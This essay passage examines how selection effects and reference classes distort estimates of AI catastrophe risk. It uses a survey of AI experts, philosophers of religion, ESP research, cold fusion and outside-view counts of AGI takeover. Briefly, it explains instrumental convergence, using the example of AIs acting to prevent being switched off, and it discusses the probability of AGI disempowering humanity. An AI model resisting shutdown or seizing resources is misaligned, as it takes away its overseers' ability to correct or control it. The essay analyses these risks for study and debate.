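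Bensinger replied that we would also expect to see many arguments for danger if the danger were real. To discount them, a critic has to explain why people made them, and he thought MIRI's history suggested a bias toward optimism instead. The institute began by aiming to speed up AI, in a circle of technology enthusiasts, and it lost an early donor, Peter Thiel, as it grew more pessimistic. Bensinger thought the most important selection effect lowered estimates of the danger, because machine-learning researchers are far more numerous and have professional reasons to play it down or avoid the subject.

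Bensinger is right that the advantage shrinks, but it may shrink slowly. Suppose argument strength follows a bell curve and each side puts forward the best argument it has found. If one side has ten arguments and the other has one, the larger side's best is stronger by 1.5 standard deviations on average. The lead is 1.0 with 100 arguments to ten, and still 0.7 with 1,000 to 100. The number of machine-learning researchers doesn't help his case much either. If most of them avoid the subject, they produce few arguments about it, which was Sempere's complaint. AI Impacts' list of counterarguments shows that people who study the risk produce some too, but those people are among the readers who didn't drop out.

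The history of MIRI is Bensinger's best evidence. Its founders changed their minds despite their own hopes and those of Thiel, a funder, so by the standard of *Ingroup deference* their belief deserves extra weight. But this applies to a handful of people, and is little reason to give extra weight to the beliefs of those who joined once the institute was known for its pessimism.

Some people who fear AI argue the opposite, that the public arguments for danger are too weak because nobody can safely publish the best ones. The most convincing argument for imminent danger might show which few solvable problems stand between current systems and one that could kill everyone, and so help someone build it. Anyone who believed they had such an argument would keep quiet. Someone who had found a way to make AI safe would not have this reason to hide it, so the secrecy weakens only the public case for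 danger.

Fields do overlook things, so it seems too quick to conclude, as one LessWrong commenter did, that if a simple change to the best public methods were enough, many other people would already have thought of it. A better reason for caution is that a recipe for dangerous AI would mostly be evidence that it could arrive soon, and much less evidence about whether its makers would lose control of it. People who know a secret argument can also state a probability without giving their reasons, so their estimates should already reflect it. A reader who raises her estimate further to allow for arguments she hasn't seen can't tell how far to raise it.

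### What AI experts know about the arguments

A survey should be able to show whether doubters have engaged with the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew the main ideas and what they believed about the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and alignment researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. Only 111 answered, of whom about two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and 9% on AI safety.

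The answers clustered around two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

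| Statement | Alignment researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The alignment researchers' averages need caution because every one that Field reports is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people.

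Field's abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, an AI with the goal of curing a disease and one with the goal of winning at chess would both do worse if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent it. But the body of the paper shows that 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the other 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the share who had at least heard of it must be above 37%.

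Even so, most of these experts didn't know the term for a central idea in the case for AI risk. But 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory, so not knowing a term may be weak evidence about anyone's competence. And 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, so many had met the idea, or worked it out, without learning its name.

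Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

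The paper's conclusion calls the link strong, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the true value could plausibly lie between −0.40 and −0.05. The alignment researchers may also explain much of the correlation, because they came from a fellowship that selects people for their interest in the risk and teaches them the vocabulary. Field seems to have recorded occupations for about 86 people. If the seven alignment researchers among them scored two points above everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15.

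More importantly, either persuasion or selection could explain the link between familiarity and worry. Experts may read about instrumental convergence, find it convincing and start to worry. Or those who already worry may read about it, while those who think the subject silly stop before they reach the term. In the five-step example, 60% of the people who reach the fifth step accept the conclusion and nobody who stopped earlier does, so familiarity and belief are correlated even if every step is worthless. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to answer the email.

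The survey did include a test that could separate the two explanations. Each respondent was randomly assigned one of four short readings: a summary of the risk by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Because assignment was random, prior interest couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect.

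This is weak evidence against persuasion. The readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past them, or about 22 per reading. If a person's answer typically varies by three quarters of a point between ratings, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more. The 24 people who left had already rated the statements. If they were less worried at the start than the 87 who stayed, that would be an example of Trammell's filter.

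A better experiment would recruit AI researchers who hadn't studied the risk, record their estimates, and pay them to read for perhaps 20 hours. It would randomly assign them to read the best case for concern, the best case against it, both, or something unrelated. It would record everyone's estimates again some months later, including those of people who quit, and the analysis would keep everyone in their assigned groups. If persuasion explains Field's result, the people who read the case for concern should end up more worried than those who read something unrelated. If selection explains it, those two groups should end up about equally worried, and the people who go on to read more in their own time should be the ones who were most worried at the start. About 100 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points. The group that read both sides would be the most useful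 for judging the arguments, since a one-sided reading list can persuade people of something false.

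## Philosophy of religion, parapsychology and cold fusion

Most of the measurements that could separate selection from learning don't exist for AI risk. Some are available for older disputes in which people also argued about whether believers had entered the field because they already believed.

### Why most philosophers of religion believe in God

In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 931 professional philosophers from 99 departments on 30 philosophical questions. On the existence of God, 72.8% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 14.6% theism, according to Skeptic Ink's *80 of specialists believe in god* (2013). Philosophers of religion gave nearly the opposite answer. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) compares them with other philosophers in three surveys. The last row of the table comes from Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 follow-up survey, reported in *Philosophers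 on Philosophy* (2023).

| Survey | Theists among philosophers of religion | Theists among other philosophers | Total sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bourget and Chalmers, 2009 | 72.3% | 11.6% | 931 |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, 2016 | 73.1% | 23.9% | 802 |
| De Cruz, 2017 | 60.5% | 15% | 518 |
| Bourget and Chalmers, 2020 | 69.5% | 18.9% (all respondents) | 1,785 |

The 69.5% comes from the 2020 survey's website, as reported in Reflections on What Matters' *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think*. The apparent rise in theism among all philosophers, from 14.6% to 18.9%, may not be real. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the two figures, because in 2020 they invited a broader group, made it easier to endorse several answers and left out people who skipped the question.

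In the 2009 numbers, about 136 of the 931 philosophers were theists, and about 34 of those, or one in four, specialised in philosophy of religion. Only about 13 of the other 795 did, or one in 60. If nobody changed their mind after specialising, this difference is all due to the entry filter, and theists were about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to enter the subject.

The writer at Skeptic Ink strongly suspected that the specialists had chosen their career because they already believed, but perhaps people did change their minds. Edward Feser, a philosopher who had moved from atheism to theism, suggested on the blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) that specialists' belief could be a sign that the arguments for God are good, since specialists have studied them in the most depth.

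De Cruz tested this by asking 139 philosophers of religion why they had entered the field and how their beliefs had changed. About 44% cited their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for entering, and 33% cited an interest in the philosophical questions. Only 7%, all of them Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their views. The 44% figure is probably too low, because people like to present themselves as guided by argument.

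Of the respondents, 118 were clearly theists, atheists or agnostics. Eleven of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. This means about 86 of the 118 started out as believers, so the share of believers went from 73% to 72%. If learning had produced the gap between specialists and other philosophers, we would expect the specialists to have started much closer to everyone else.

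The same answers also give Feser's side some support. De Cruz emphasises that nonbelievers in the field are more likely to be former believers than believers are to be former nonbelievers, and explains this by saying that the subject attracts people with a religious background. But people who began as nonbelievers were more likely to change their minds. Of those 32 people, 11 (34%) gained a belief, while 12 of the 86 who began as believers (14%) lost theirs. If philosophers in general changed their minds at those rates, a group that was 11.6% theist would end up about 40% theist.

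That projection is hard to trust because the 32 were atypical nonbelievers. They found the question of God interesting enough to make a career of it, and some may already have been wavering. The survey also missed anyone who lost their faith and then moved to another branch of philosophy. Many of the respondents who lost their faith did so early. One began university as a theist and started moving toward atheism in his second year, while reading Hume.

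Alternatively, philosophers in general may start out about as religious as the specialists, but only those who study the arguments for God keep their faith. The gap would then come from learning, even though the specialists' own numbers barely moved. Testing this would require asking philosophers in other branches what they used to believe, but De Cruz's survey covered only philosophers of religion.

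Selection may also have shaped the atheist majority among philosophers. Reflections on What Matters, whose author came to theism through studying the arguments, suggests that undergraduates often find philosophy hostile to religion, so believers leave and atheists stay. The profession then teaches the next students in the same spirit. This is plausible, but nobody in the dispute has counted the believers who left. Even if selection among philosophers at large is as strong as the essay suggests, that wouldn't make the specialists' figure more reliable. Both groups' opinions would be poor evidence about God, and readers would have to rely on the arguments.

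Knowing about the selection effect matters less to someone inside the field than to an outsider. De Cruz argues that a Christian philosopher who learns that his upbringing drew him to the subject has no new reason to doubt his conclusions, unless Christians are worse at philosophy. The philosopher can still examine his reasons one by one, but an outsider who only counts how many experts hold each view can't, so for her the selection effect removes most of the count's value as evidence.

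De Cruz is more troubled by the narrow range of views the field considers. Her sample included 80 Christians, four Jews and one Muslim, and she thinks the options philosophers of religion never examined give them a better reason for doubt than their motives do. Studies she cites found that theists rate arguments for God's existence more highly, while atheists favor arguments against it. In *Religious disagreement*, she reports a separate study of academic philosophers, which found that their religious beliefs, their training and any recent change of outlook all affected how they assessed religious disagreements. Selection into the field therefore still matters after entry, because people who entered with different beliefs can read the same argument and move further apart.

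### Who doubted extrasensory perception

Parapsychologists study extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to learn things without using the known senses, such as by reading someone's mind. Someone who thought ESP impossible would have little reason to spend a career on it, so an entry filter seems almost certain. But the Parapsychological Association didn't require its members to believe in such powers, and Marcello Truzzi, the editor of *Zetetic Scholar* (1979), a journal about disputed claims, pointed out that some of them didn't.

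Surveys of other academics show how much opinion can vary outside the field. In the same issue, Mahlon Wagner and Mary Monnet reported a survey of American college professors, conducted mostly in 1973. About half replied, 1,188 in all, and 66% of them thought ESP was an established fact or a likely possibility. The table separates the psychologists from the other social scientists.

| Field | ESP is a fact or likely | ESP is impossible |
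| --- | --- | --- |
| Arts | 79% | 2% |
| Education | 74% | 1% |
| Humanities | 73% | 4% |
| Social sciences except psychology | 66% | 0% |
| Natural sciences | 55% | 3% |
| Psychology | 34% | 34% |

Psychologists made up about 6% of the sample but more than half of those who called ESP impossible. They also had the most relevant skill, because most of the evidence for ESP came from experiments on people, which can go wrong in ways that chemists and historians seldom have to think about. A subject may pick up an unintended cue, or an experimenter who hopes for a hit may record the results carelessly. Wagner and Monnet suggested that familiarity with research design and its pitfalls might explain the psychologists' doubts.

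Some subjects also cheat, and conjurors are probably better than psychologists at noticing it. Persi Diaconis, a Stanford statistician and skilled conjuror, had both kinds of relevant training. He published a critique of ESP research in *Science*, and many parapsychologists regarded him as a friendly critic. General scientific distinction was a poor substitute for these skills. In a critique of parapsychology, the psychologist James Alcock lists eminent scientists who took an interest in it, including Lord Rayleigh and Wolfgang Pauli, who won Nobel Prizes for physics research that did not involve subjects who might try to fool them.

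But skill doesn't protect anyone from bias. In an experiment that Wagner and Monnet describe, Goodstein and Brazis sent 1,000 psychologists a summary of an astrology study, with positive findings in some copies and negative findings in others. Those who saw the negative findings rated the study as more valid and better designed. Only 282 replied, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. Still, the psychologists seem to have known how to find flaws in a study and to have looked harder for them when they disliked the result, a bias parapsychologists had long complained about.

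The share of surveyed psychologists who thought ESP a fact or likely rose from 8% in 1938 to 17% in 1952 and 34% in 1973. The share who called it impossible was 14%, then 10%, then 34%. Wagner and Monnet describe this as growing hostility, but belief had also doubled, and the undecided share had fallen from 40% to 10%. Some of the change may come from who was asked, because the last survey included only 73 psychologists, all from college faculties, while the earlier ones polled members of the American Psychological Association.

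Professors' views of ESP varied with what they had read about it. Among all the professors, 77% of those who cited books by J. B. Rhine and other parapsychologists were favourable to ESP, compared with 63% of the rest. People interested in ESP probably chose to read these books, just as AI experts interested in AI risk probably learned its vocabulary. Professors who cited scientific journals were more likely to hold extreme views, either for or against ESP, which Wagner and Monnet took as a sign that believers and disbelievers were reading different journals. Natural scientists relied more than others on hearsay and on general grounds for thinking ESP unlikely, so their doubt was less informed than the psychologists', even if it was just as correct.

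The contrast between scientists and humanities scholars may not hold everywhere, since Alcock reports Canadian surveys that found no clear difference. But Wagner and Monnet mention in a closing note a Canadian thesis that also found psychologists sceptical. In this case a reader would have done better to ask the people who knew how such experiments fail than the people who ran them or professors in general.

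### Cold fusion and the cost of looking

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that atomic nuclei were reacting at room temperature, which became known as cold fusion. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the effect and failed, and a year later the editor of *Nature* declared the subject finished. A small group of researchers, some of them at well-known laboratories, continued to report excess heat.

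*Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) argues that most scientists then stopped investigating cold fusion, for reasons unconnected with the evidence. Price, a philosopher of science, calls this a reputation trap. Anyone who takes cold fusion seriously risks sharing its bad name, so people outside the field stay away and nobody listens to those inside. New positive results are ignored because everyone "knows", from the failure of the early replications, that the subject is pseudoscience. But a failed replication is only a provisional reason for doubt, so later successes should interest scientists.

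There is some direct testimony for this. Carl Gotzmer, the chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory, said that people who had worked on cold fusion considered it "a career ender". Two Swedish physicists reported that a journal's editors had declined to send their paper for review. Price's own essay on the subject was dropped from an anthology of science writing after a physicist on the committee vetoed it. These examples come from people who were sympathetic to the field or at least willing to work in it, and the editors may have rejected the Swedish paper because it was bad.

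If Price is right, a reputational cost distorts opinion inside the field as well as outside it. Suppose that 1,000 physicists have a median estimate of 1% that cold fusion is real, with the spread of 1.5 in log-odds used earlier. If looking into it costs only some time, perhaps everyone above 5% would do so. That is about 136 people, with a median estimate of 9%. If looking could also end a career, perhaps only those above 30% would bother. Then six people remain, and their median is 38%. The stigma has removed almost all the moderate investigators and left a handful of enthusiasts, whom everyone else finds easy to dismiss. (The thresholds are invented, and physicists may disagree less than this.)

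The best check on both groups is to ask people who were not enthusiasts but had to consider the question. The US Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion in 1989 and remained reluctant to fund it. Its second review, in 2004, used 18 reviewers whom Price describes as rather sceptical physicists. Six found the evidence for low-energy nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing, including one who was completely convinced, and twelve did not. The panel agreed almost unanimously that funding agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals.

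Michael McKubre, a leading cold fusion researcher, later said that the nine reviewers who attended a one-day meeting were almost uniformly positive. Only six of the 18 reviewers were even somewhat convinced, so at least three of those nine were not, and McKubre must have meant that they were positive in some weaker sense.

Price points out that one in 18 is more than 5%, the probability at which he thinks a claim like this deserves serious attention. But the share of reviewers who were convinced is not the probability that the claim is true. If the convinced reviewer put that probability at 95%, the five who were somewhat convinced at 30%, and the other twelve at 1%, the average would be 14% but the median would be 1%. The review therefore supports Price only for readers who would give a lot of weight to a few convinced experts.

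Google later funded a much more extensive test, spending about $10 million on a search for cold fusion with researchers at several universities and laboratories. The team published its results in *Nature* in 2019. Curtis Berlinguette, the lead author, said he had joined out of curiosity and hadn't known enough about the subject beforehand to have an opinion. McKubre had helped start the project, so its critics can't easily object that believers had no influence on it. The team found no evidence of the effect that Fleischmann and Pons had claimed. A different set-up, with deuterium plasma around a palladium wire, did produce a low level of fusion, but that was not the disputed effect.

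The team also said it had never managed to create the conditions under which cold fusion is supposed to occur. It concluded that continued scepticism was justified, but that the 1989 dismissal of cold fusion might have been premature. The failure to create those conditions makes the result weaker evidence against cold fusion, but it is still some evidence. Other researchers had been claiming for 30 years to produce the effect with smaller budgets, and if they were right, a careful and well-funded team should have had a better chance of seeing it.

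What happened next is probably the best evidence for the reputation trap. A negative result should have discouraged people from entering the field. Instead, Gotzmer's laboratory organised a group of government laboratories to study the question, and he said that the impetus came from seeing the Google paper in *Nature*. The European Union also funded two projects, with about €4 million and €5.7 million for 2020 to 2024, and its description of one of them mentions Google's work. The paper made cold fusion no more likely to be real, but it did make the subject more respectable. If respectability was enough to bring people in, its absence had probably been keeping some of them out. (The need for clean energy had also become more pressing, and NASA researchers had reported a related kind of fusion in 2020.)

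When the Department of Energy's agency for speculative research held a workshop on cold fusion in October 2021, there was still no widely accepted experiment that could produce the effect on demand.

### Price's warning about warnings

Price became interested in cold fusion in 2011, after a friend joked on Facebook about an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. Soon afterwards he helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and he came to see cold fusion as the kind of disreputable science the centre would have to deal with. In an early discussion he told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of the issues they wanted to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees replied that this was why the project was important. In 2017 the centre held a workshop on unconventional science, with speakers who studied AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering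 and cold fusion.

These subjects are connected by the harm that wrongly dismissing a claim can do. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many people who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. A criminal court accepts the opposite error, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Science usually works more like the court, and in most fields this does little harm because correct ideas are eventually accepted. Scientists ignored Barbara McClintock's work on mobile genes for years before it won a Nobel prize. But a correct warning of catastrophe might be accepted too late. Price therefore proposes that the more disastrous a possibility is, the more improbable it should have to be before scientists ignore it.

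His critics mostly accepted that principle but denied that cold fusion met it, because they thought the probability was far below 5%. In a 2016 editorial, *New Scientist* said instead that private investors could take the risk and the rewards, while public money should go elsewhere. The science writer Philip Ball compared cold fusion with earlier episodes such as N-rays and polywater, in which researchers defended effects that were hard to detect and turned out not to exist. On this view, cold fusion's bad reputation summarizes the evidence, and scientists who rely on it save time they would otherwise spend checking one hopeless claim after another.

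Several critics also bet against Price. He would win if, after three years, either of two inventors had produced fairly convincing evidence of a device that generated substantial excess heat. In March 2019 he conceded that one of them, Andrea Rossi, had failed, and said there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's business dealings. But he thought it much more likely than not that the other, Robert Godes, had succeeded. A few months later three judges, all physicists, ruled that neither inventor's evidence justified even 50% confidence. They were more open to giving the field some attention.

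The bets count against Price's judgement of cold fusion more than against his argument about reputation. He had studied the field for years, met many of its researchers and come to trust them, which is how one would expect an entry filter and a sympathetic community to affect a newcomer. In 2022 he was still at least 80% confident in the heat claims of a Japanese company, Clean Planet. He asked what sceptics could know that the researchers did not, and one answer is that the sceptics knew how those researchers had been selected.

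Price's principle gives us a reason to investigate an unlikely claim when a mistake about it would do serious harm, but no reason to think the claim more likely. Someone could accept everything he says about high stakes, support a large programme of research on AI catastrophe, and still put the probability of catastrophe at 1%. Price himself wasn't sure how to lower the bar for important claims without "opening the floodgates". Fringe proposals that came to nothing far outnumber those that proved right, as he and his colleagues wrote in their funding application.

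### How strong the filters were

Of these cases, only the philosophy surveys allow a direct estimate of how strong selection is. Suppose philosophers' confidence in theism follows a bell curve, and those past the midpoint of the confidence scale call themselves theists. Then in the 2009 survey, the average specialist in philosophy of religion was 1.8 standard deviations more confident than the average philosopher in other branches. The other three surveys give 1.3 or 1.4. If opinions about AI risk have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, selection this strong would put a field's members 2.0 to 2.7 log-odds above non-members. The gap between the 25% estimate from people at the AI safety summit and the 5% estimate from AI researchers is 1.8 in log-odds. Selection as strong as in philosophy of religion could therefore produce the whole gap, even if the two groups' evidence were equally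 good.

That is probably near the upper end of what to expect. Many people acquire their religion in childhood and build a life around it before they hear of the philosophy of religion, but few grow up believing in AI catastrophe. The filter on AI risk could still be strong for other reasons, but there is no survey of entrants as good as De Cruz's to show it.

Among the professors asked about ESP, psychologists were about 0.8 standard deviations more doubtful than other social scientists. Some of this gap was presumably due to skill in judging the evidence, and some may have been due to a wish to distance psychology from parapsychology. A survey about ESP in *New Scientist* gives a rough idea of how much response bias adds. The issue sold 71,000 copies, but only 1,416 readers responded, and 67% of them were favourable. Most were scientists or technologists, so the nearest comparison is with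 the natural scientists in Wagner and Monnet's sample, of whom 55% were favourable. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, and part of it may be a difference between British and American opinion.

The selection effect among non-specialists was much weaker in philosophy. Removing the specialists from the 2009 sample lowers the share of theists from 14.6% to 11.6%, or about 0.14 standard deviations, because there were only 47 of them. A reputation trap instead stops people from learning something that might have changed their minds, so how far it distorts their opinion depends on what they would have found. Outsiders did eventually investigate cold fusion, and by 2019 they had found little that should have moved a sceptic far. The physicists who had refused to look were probably about right, though they took a risk by not checking. People who refuse to look at AI risk, whether to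 protect their reputation or their employer's profits, can't yet cite a similar result in their defence.

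## Counting how often past fringe claims came true

A reader who distrusts every group's opinion can start from how often claims in a reference class, a set of similar past claims, came true. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which works from the details of the case. The count doesn't depend on who joined a field or answered a survey. But somebody has to choose the class and compile the list, and both steps can distort the result as badly as an entry filter distorts a field's opinion.

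### A class with no successes

As an extreme example, *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* in 2010 put the success rate at 0% for both promises of very long life and beliefs in the coming of a new world. The post invited anyone who disagreed to find a class in which cryonics and superhuman AI do well, or to describe a kind of situation in which the outside view reliably fails.

Many of the replies objected to the choice of class. A user called Roko asked why the method works at all, and suggested that things with the same visible features usually share the hidden features that determine what happens to them. Cryonics and the elixir of life both promise to defeat death, but whether cryonics works depends on things like how well freezing preserves a brain, which we can't learn from the elixir's failure. Roko thought cryonics would do better in a class of medical treatments with an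 accepted scientific theory behind them. Another user pointed to people who had drowned in icy water and whose brains had survived up to an hour without air.

A user called Technologos changed each of the post's classes slightly and found successes in all of them.

| Class in the post | Class after a small change | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promises of eternal or very long life | Inventions that lengthen life considerably | Penicillin, vaccination |
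| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Inventions that changed the human condition | Agriculture, mass production, computers |
| Beliefs in almost all-powerful beings | Encounters with beings so powerful that they seemed all-powerful | Colonists in the Americas |

This is less impressive than it looks. As another user replied, the post was about predictions, and it's easy to believe in penicillin after someone has invented it. The middle column mostly describes things that worked, while a fair count would also include everyone who announced a way to prolong life and was wrong.

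A better objection is that the post's method would rule out every new technology. Until someone succeeds at something, the class of past attempts at it is either empty or full of failures. Replying to a similar point, taw said that past changes were slow and cumulative, while believers in the singularity (a transformation of the world by superhuman AI) expect a sudden one. That distinction is fair, but it means the post's reference class doesn't cover a gradual AI catastrophe.

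Some entries in the post's classes have no known outcome. Nobody can check whether the dead have eternal life in heaven, so promises of heaven can't be counted as successes or failures. Cryonics is also undecided, because it depends on what future doctors will be able to do.

Even a long run of real failures doesn't justify a probability of zero. A standard correction, based on what statisticians call the Jeffreys prior, starts with half a success and half a failure before counting anything. After n failures and no successes, it gives

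estimated success rate = 0.5/(n + 1)

which is 2.4% after 20 failures and 0.05% after 1,000. In the thread, taw agreed that the chance of something unprecedented depends on the size of the class, and added that the cases are almost never close to independent. This second point weakens the post's own argument. A thousand prophecies that failed because no god intervened are strong evidence about gods and almost none about machines. If they count as a single failure for this purpose, the formula gives 25%, which is 500 times as high.

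### Successes and failures that go missing

Suppose someone has chosen a sensible class and now has to list its members. Claims that succeed stop being fringe, so a person who thinks of fringe claims today will remember perpetual motion and forget continental drift. Many failures also disappear, because nobody preserves the papers of an inventor whose machine didn't work. The effect of both filters is

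apparent odds = true odds × (share of successes listed / share of failures listed)

Say that 1,000 claims were fringe in some past year and 50 of them, or 5%, came true. The table shows what happens if the list includes only two of the successes, only a tenth of the failures, or both.

| List | Successes | Failures | Apparent success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every claim | 50 | 950 | 5% |
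| Most successes missing | 2 | 950 | 0.2% |
| Most failures missing | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Both missing | 2 | 95 | 2.1% |

A sceptic who catalogues pseudoscience gets something like the second row, and a historian of neglected geniuses gets something like the third, even if both describe every case accurately.

Missing records are easier to detect in the history of disasters. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* found that the recorded rate rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every type of catastrophe, including famine, which better technology should have made rarer. The most likely explanation is that people kept better records, so an average over all of history would underestimate the true rate.

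The record of past catastrophe warnings is distorted because survivors always count zero human extinctions. It is also distorted because a warning can look like a false alarm when people acted on it. For example, scientists warned that certain refrigerant gases would destroy much of the ozone layer, governments restricted the gases, and the worst of the damage never happened.

The best remedy would be to take claims published in a past decade, before their outcomes were known, and check how every one turned out. One user in the 2010 thread wanted such a dataset for big, long-range forecasts about science and technology. The user argued that giving cryonics a 5% chance contradicts the outside view only if substantially fewer than 5% of similar forecasts came true.

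### Five ways to count towards extinction

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to measure such rates for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. The table shows five classes and the chance of extinction over 50 years that each suggests.

| Class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Range | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
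| Arrivals of a much more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Other possible causes of human extinction | Estimated chance that they kill everyone | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | Extinction rate, given none so far | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
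| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |

The arithmetic mean of the probabilities across the classes is 3.8%, while the geometric mean, which gives tiny estimates much more influence, is 0.03%. Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable ways of combining the classes give starting probabilities of extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

The species class has the most weight. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) and 67% of their genera (the broader groups to which species belong) died out shortly after humans arrived. But no other great ape seems to have caused extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divides the 50% by eight, the number of great ape species, which gives 6%, and by about 450, the number of primate species, which gives 0.1%. The choice among these figures depends on whether AGI would resemble humans in particular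 or clever animals in general. Half of the weight goes to the assumption that AGI would act no faster than a biological species, in which case it would cause almost no extinctions in 50 years.

Humans can count the animals they wiped out, so this class, unlike most of the others, avoids the problem of survivors always counting zero.

The estimate for past inventions depends on the unit of counting. Freitas-Groff searched a timeline of inventions for those that might plausibly have seemed likely to cause an extinction-scale catastrophe, and applied the same formula as above. Counting broad categories gives 5%, which implies nine categories, while counting individual inventions gives 0.6%, which implies 81. Surviving nine categories is also weak evidence. If each had carried a 40% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine. Freitas-Groff treats the estimates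 from this class as something like an upper limit, because they ignore everything else we know, such as how long humans have already survived.

The class of other possible causes includes asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. Its highest figure comes from extrapolating the death tolls of past bioterrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone. Freitas-Groff expects this class to give estimates that are too low, because an AI with goals might pursue survivors, unlike an asteroid. The remaining classes are much less informative, as Freitas-Groff says. The 59% for consumer products is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, and most recalls are a poor analogy for human extinction. The figures for AI systems extrapolate from a handful of deaths, using statistical distributions that all failed tests of fit. One of the averages for that class must be a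 mistake, because it is higher than the class's highest estimate.

Freitas-Groff separately estimated how much of humanity's resources AGI would control, using classes such as the share of land that humans use and the share of assets that corporations own. The estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%. These aren't probabilities of disempowerment because, as Freitas-Groff explained in the comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, people might still decide what the AI systems do with those resources.

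A commenter there suggested a closer comparison, the fate of other human species when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and found that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of perhaps one of about 18 species, or roughly 6%, but left it out because the evidence was too unclear. Another commenter thought AGI differed too much from everything in these classes for the comparison to be informative.

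Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise that required many subjective judgements, and says that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large". The exercise is still useful for showing which comparison a given estimate depends on. Among these classes, only the megafauna support a chance of extinction well above one half. Someone whose estimate is one in 20,000 has to rely on asteroids and similar threats, and explain why AI would be no more dangerous.

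A count can also help with questions about causes, as the megafauna extinctions show. Humans arrived suddenly in the Americas and Australia and wiped out 62% to 80% of the megafauna there, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. If the sudden arrival explains the difference, the speed of AI progress could matter a great deal.

### When a count should override an argument

The experiments that support the outside view concern everyday predictions. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, a reply to taw, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they said they had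 with similar work in the past.

Yudkowsky accepts these results but thinks they apply only when the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other, like another ball drawn from the same barrel. Self-improving AI fails this test, so everyone can choose the comparison group that suits them. taw grouped it with failed prophecies and predicted that nothing much would happen. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the beginnings of farming and industry and predicted a huge acceleration of growth. If he had to choose, Yudkowsky would group it with the origin of life.

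Hanson used past growth rates to forecast a new era in which the economy doubles every week or two. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, while the modern economy doubles about every 15 years. Dividing 15 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives three weeks, five weeks or three months, so people who agree on the reference class can still get different answers. We can't tell from these figures whether humans would survive the new era. *Model Combination and Adjustment* sensibly recommends that people say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", and use several.

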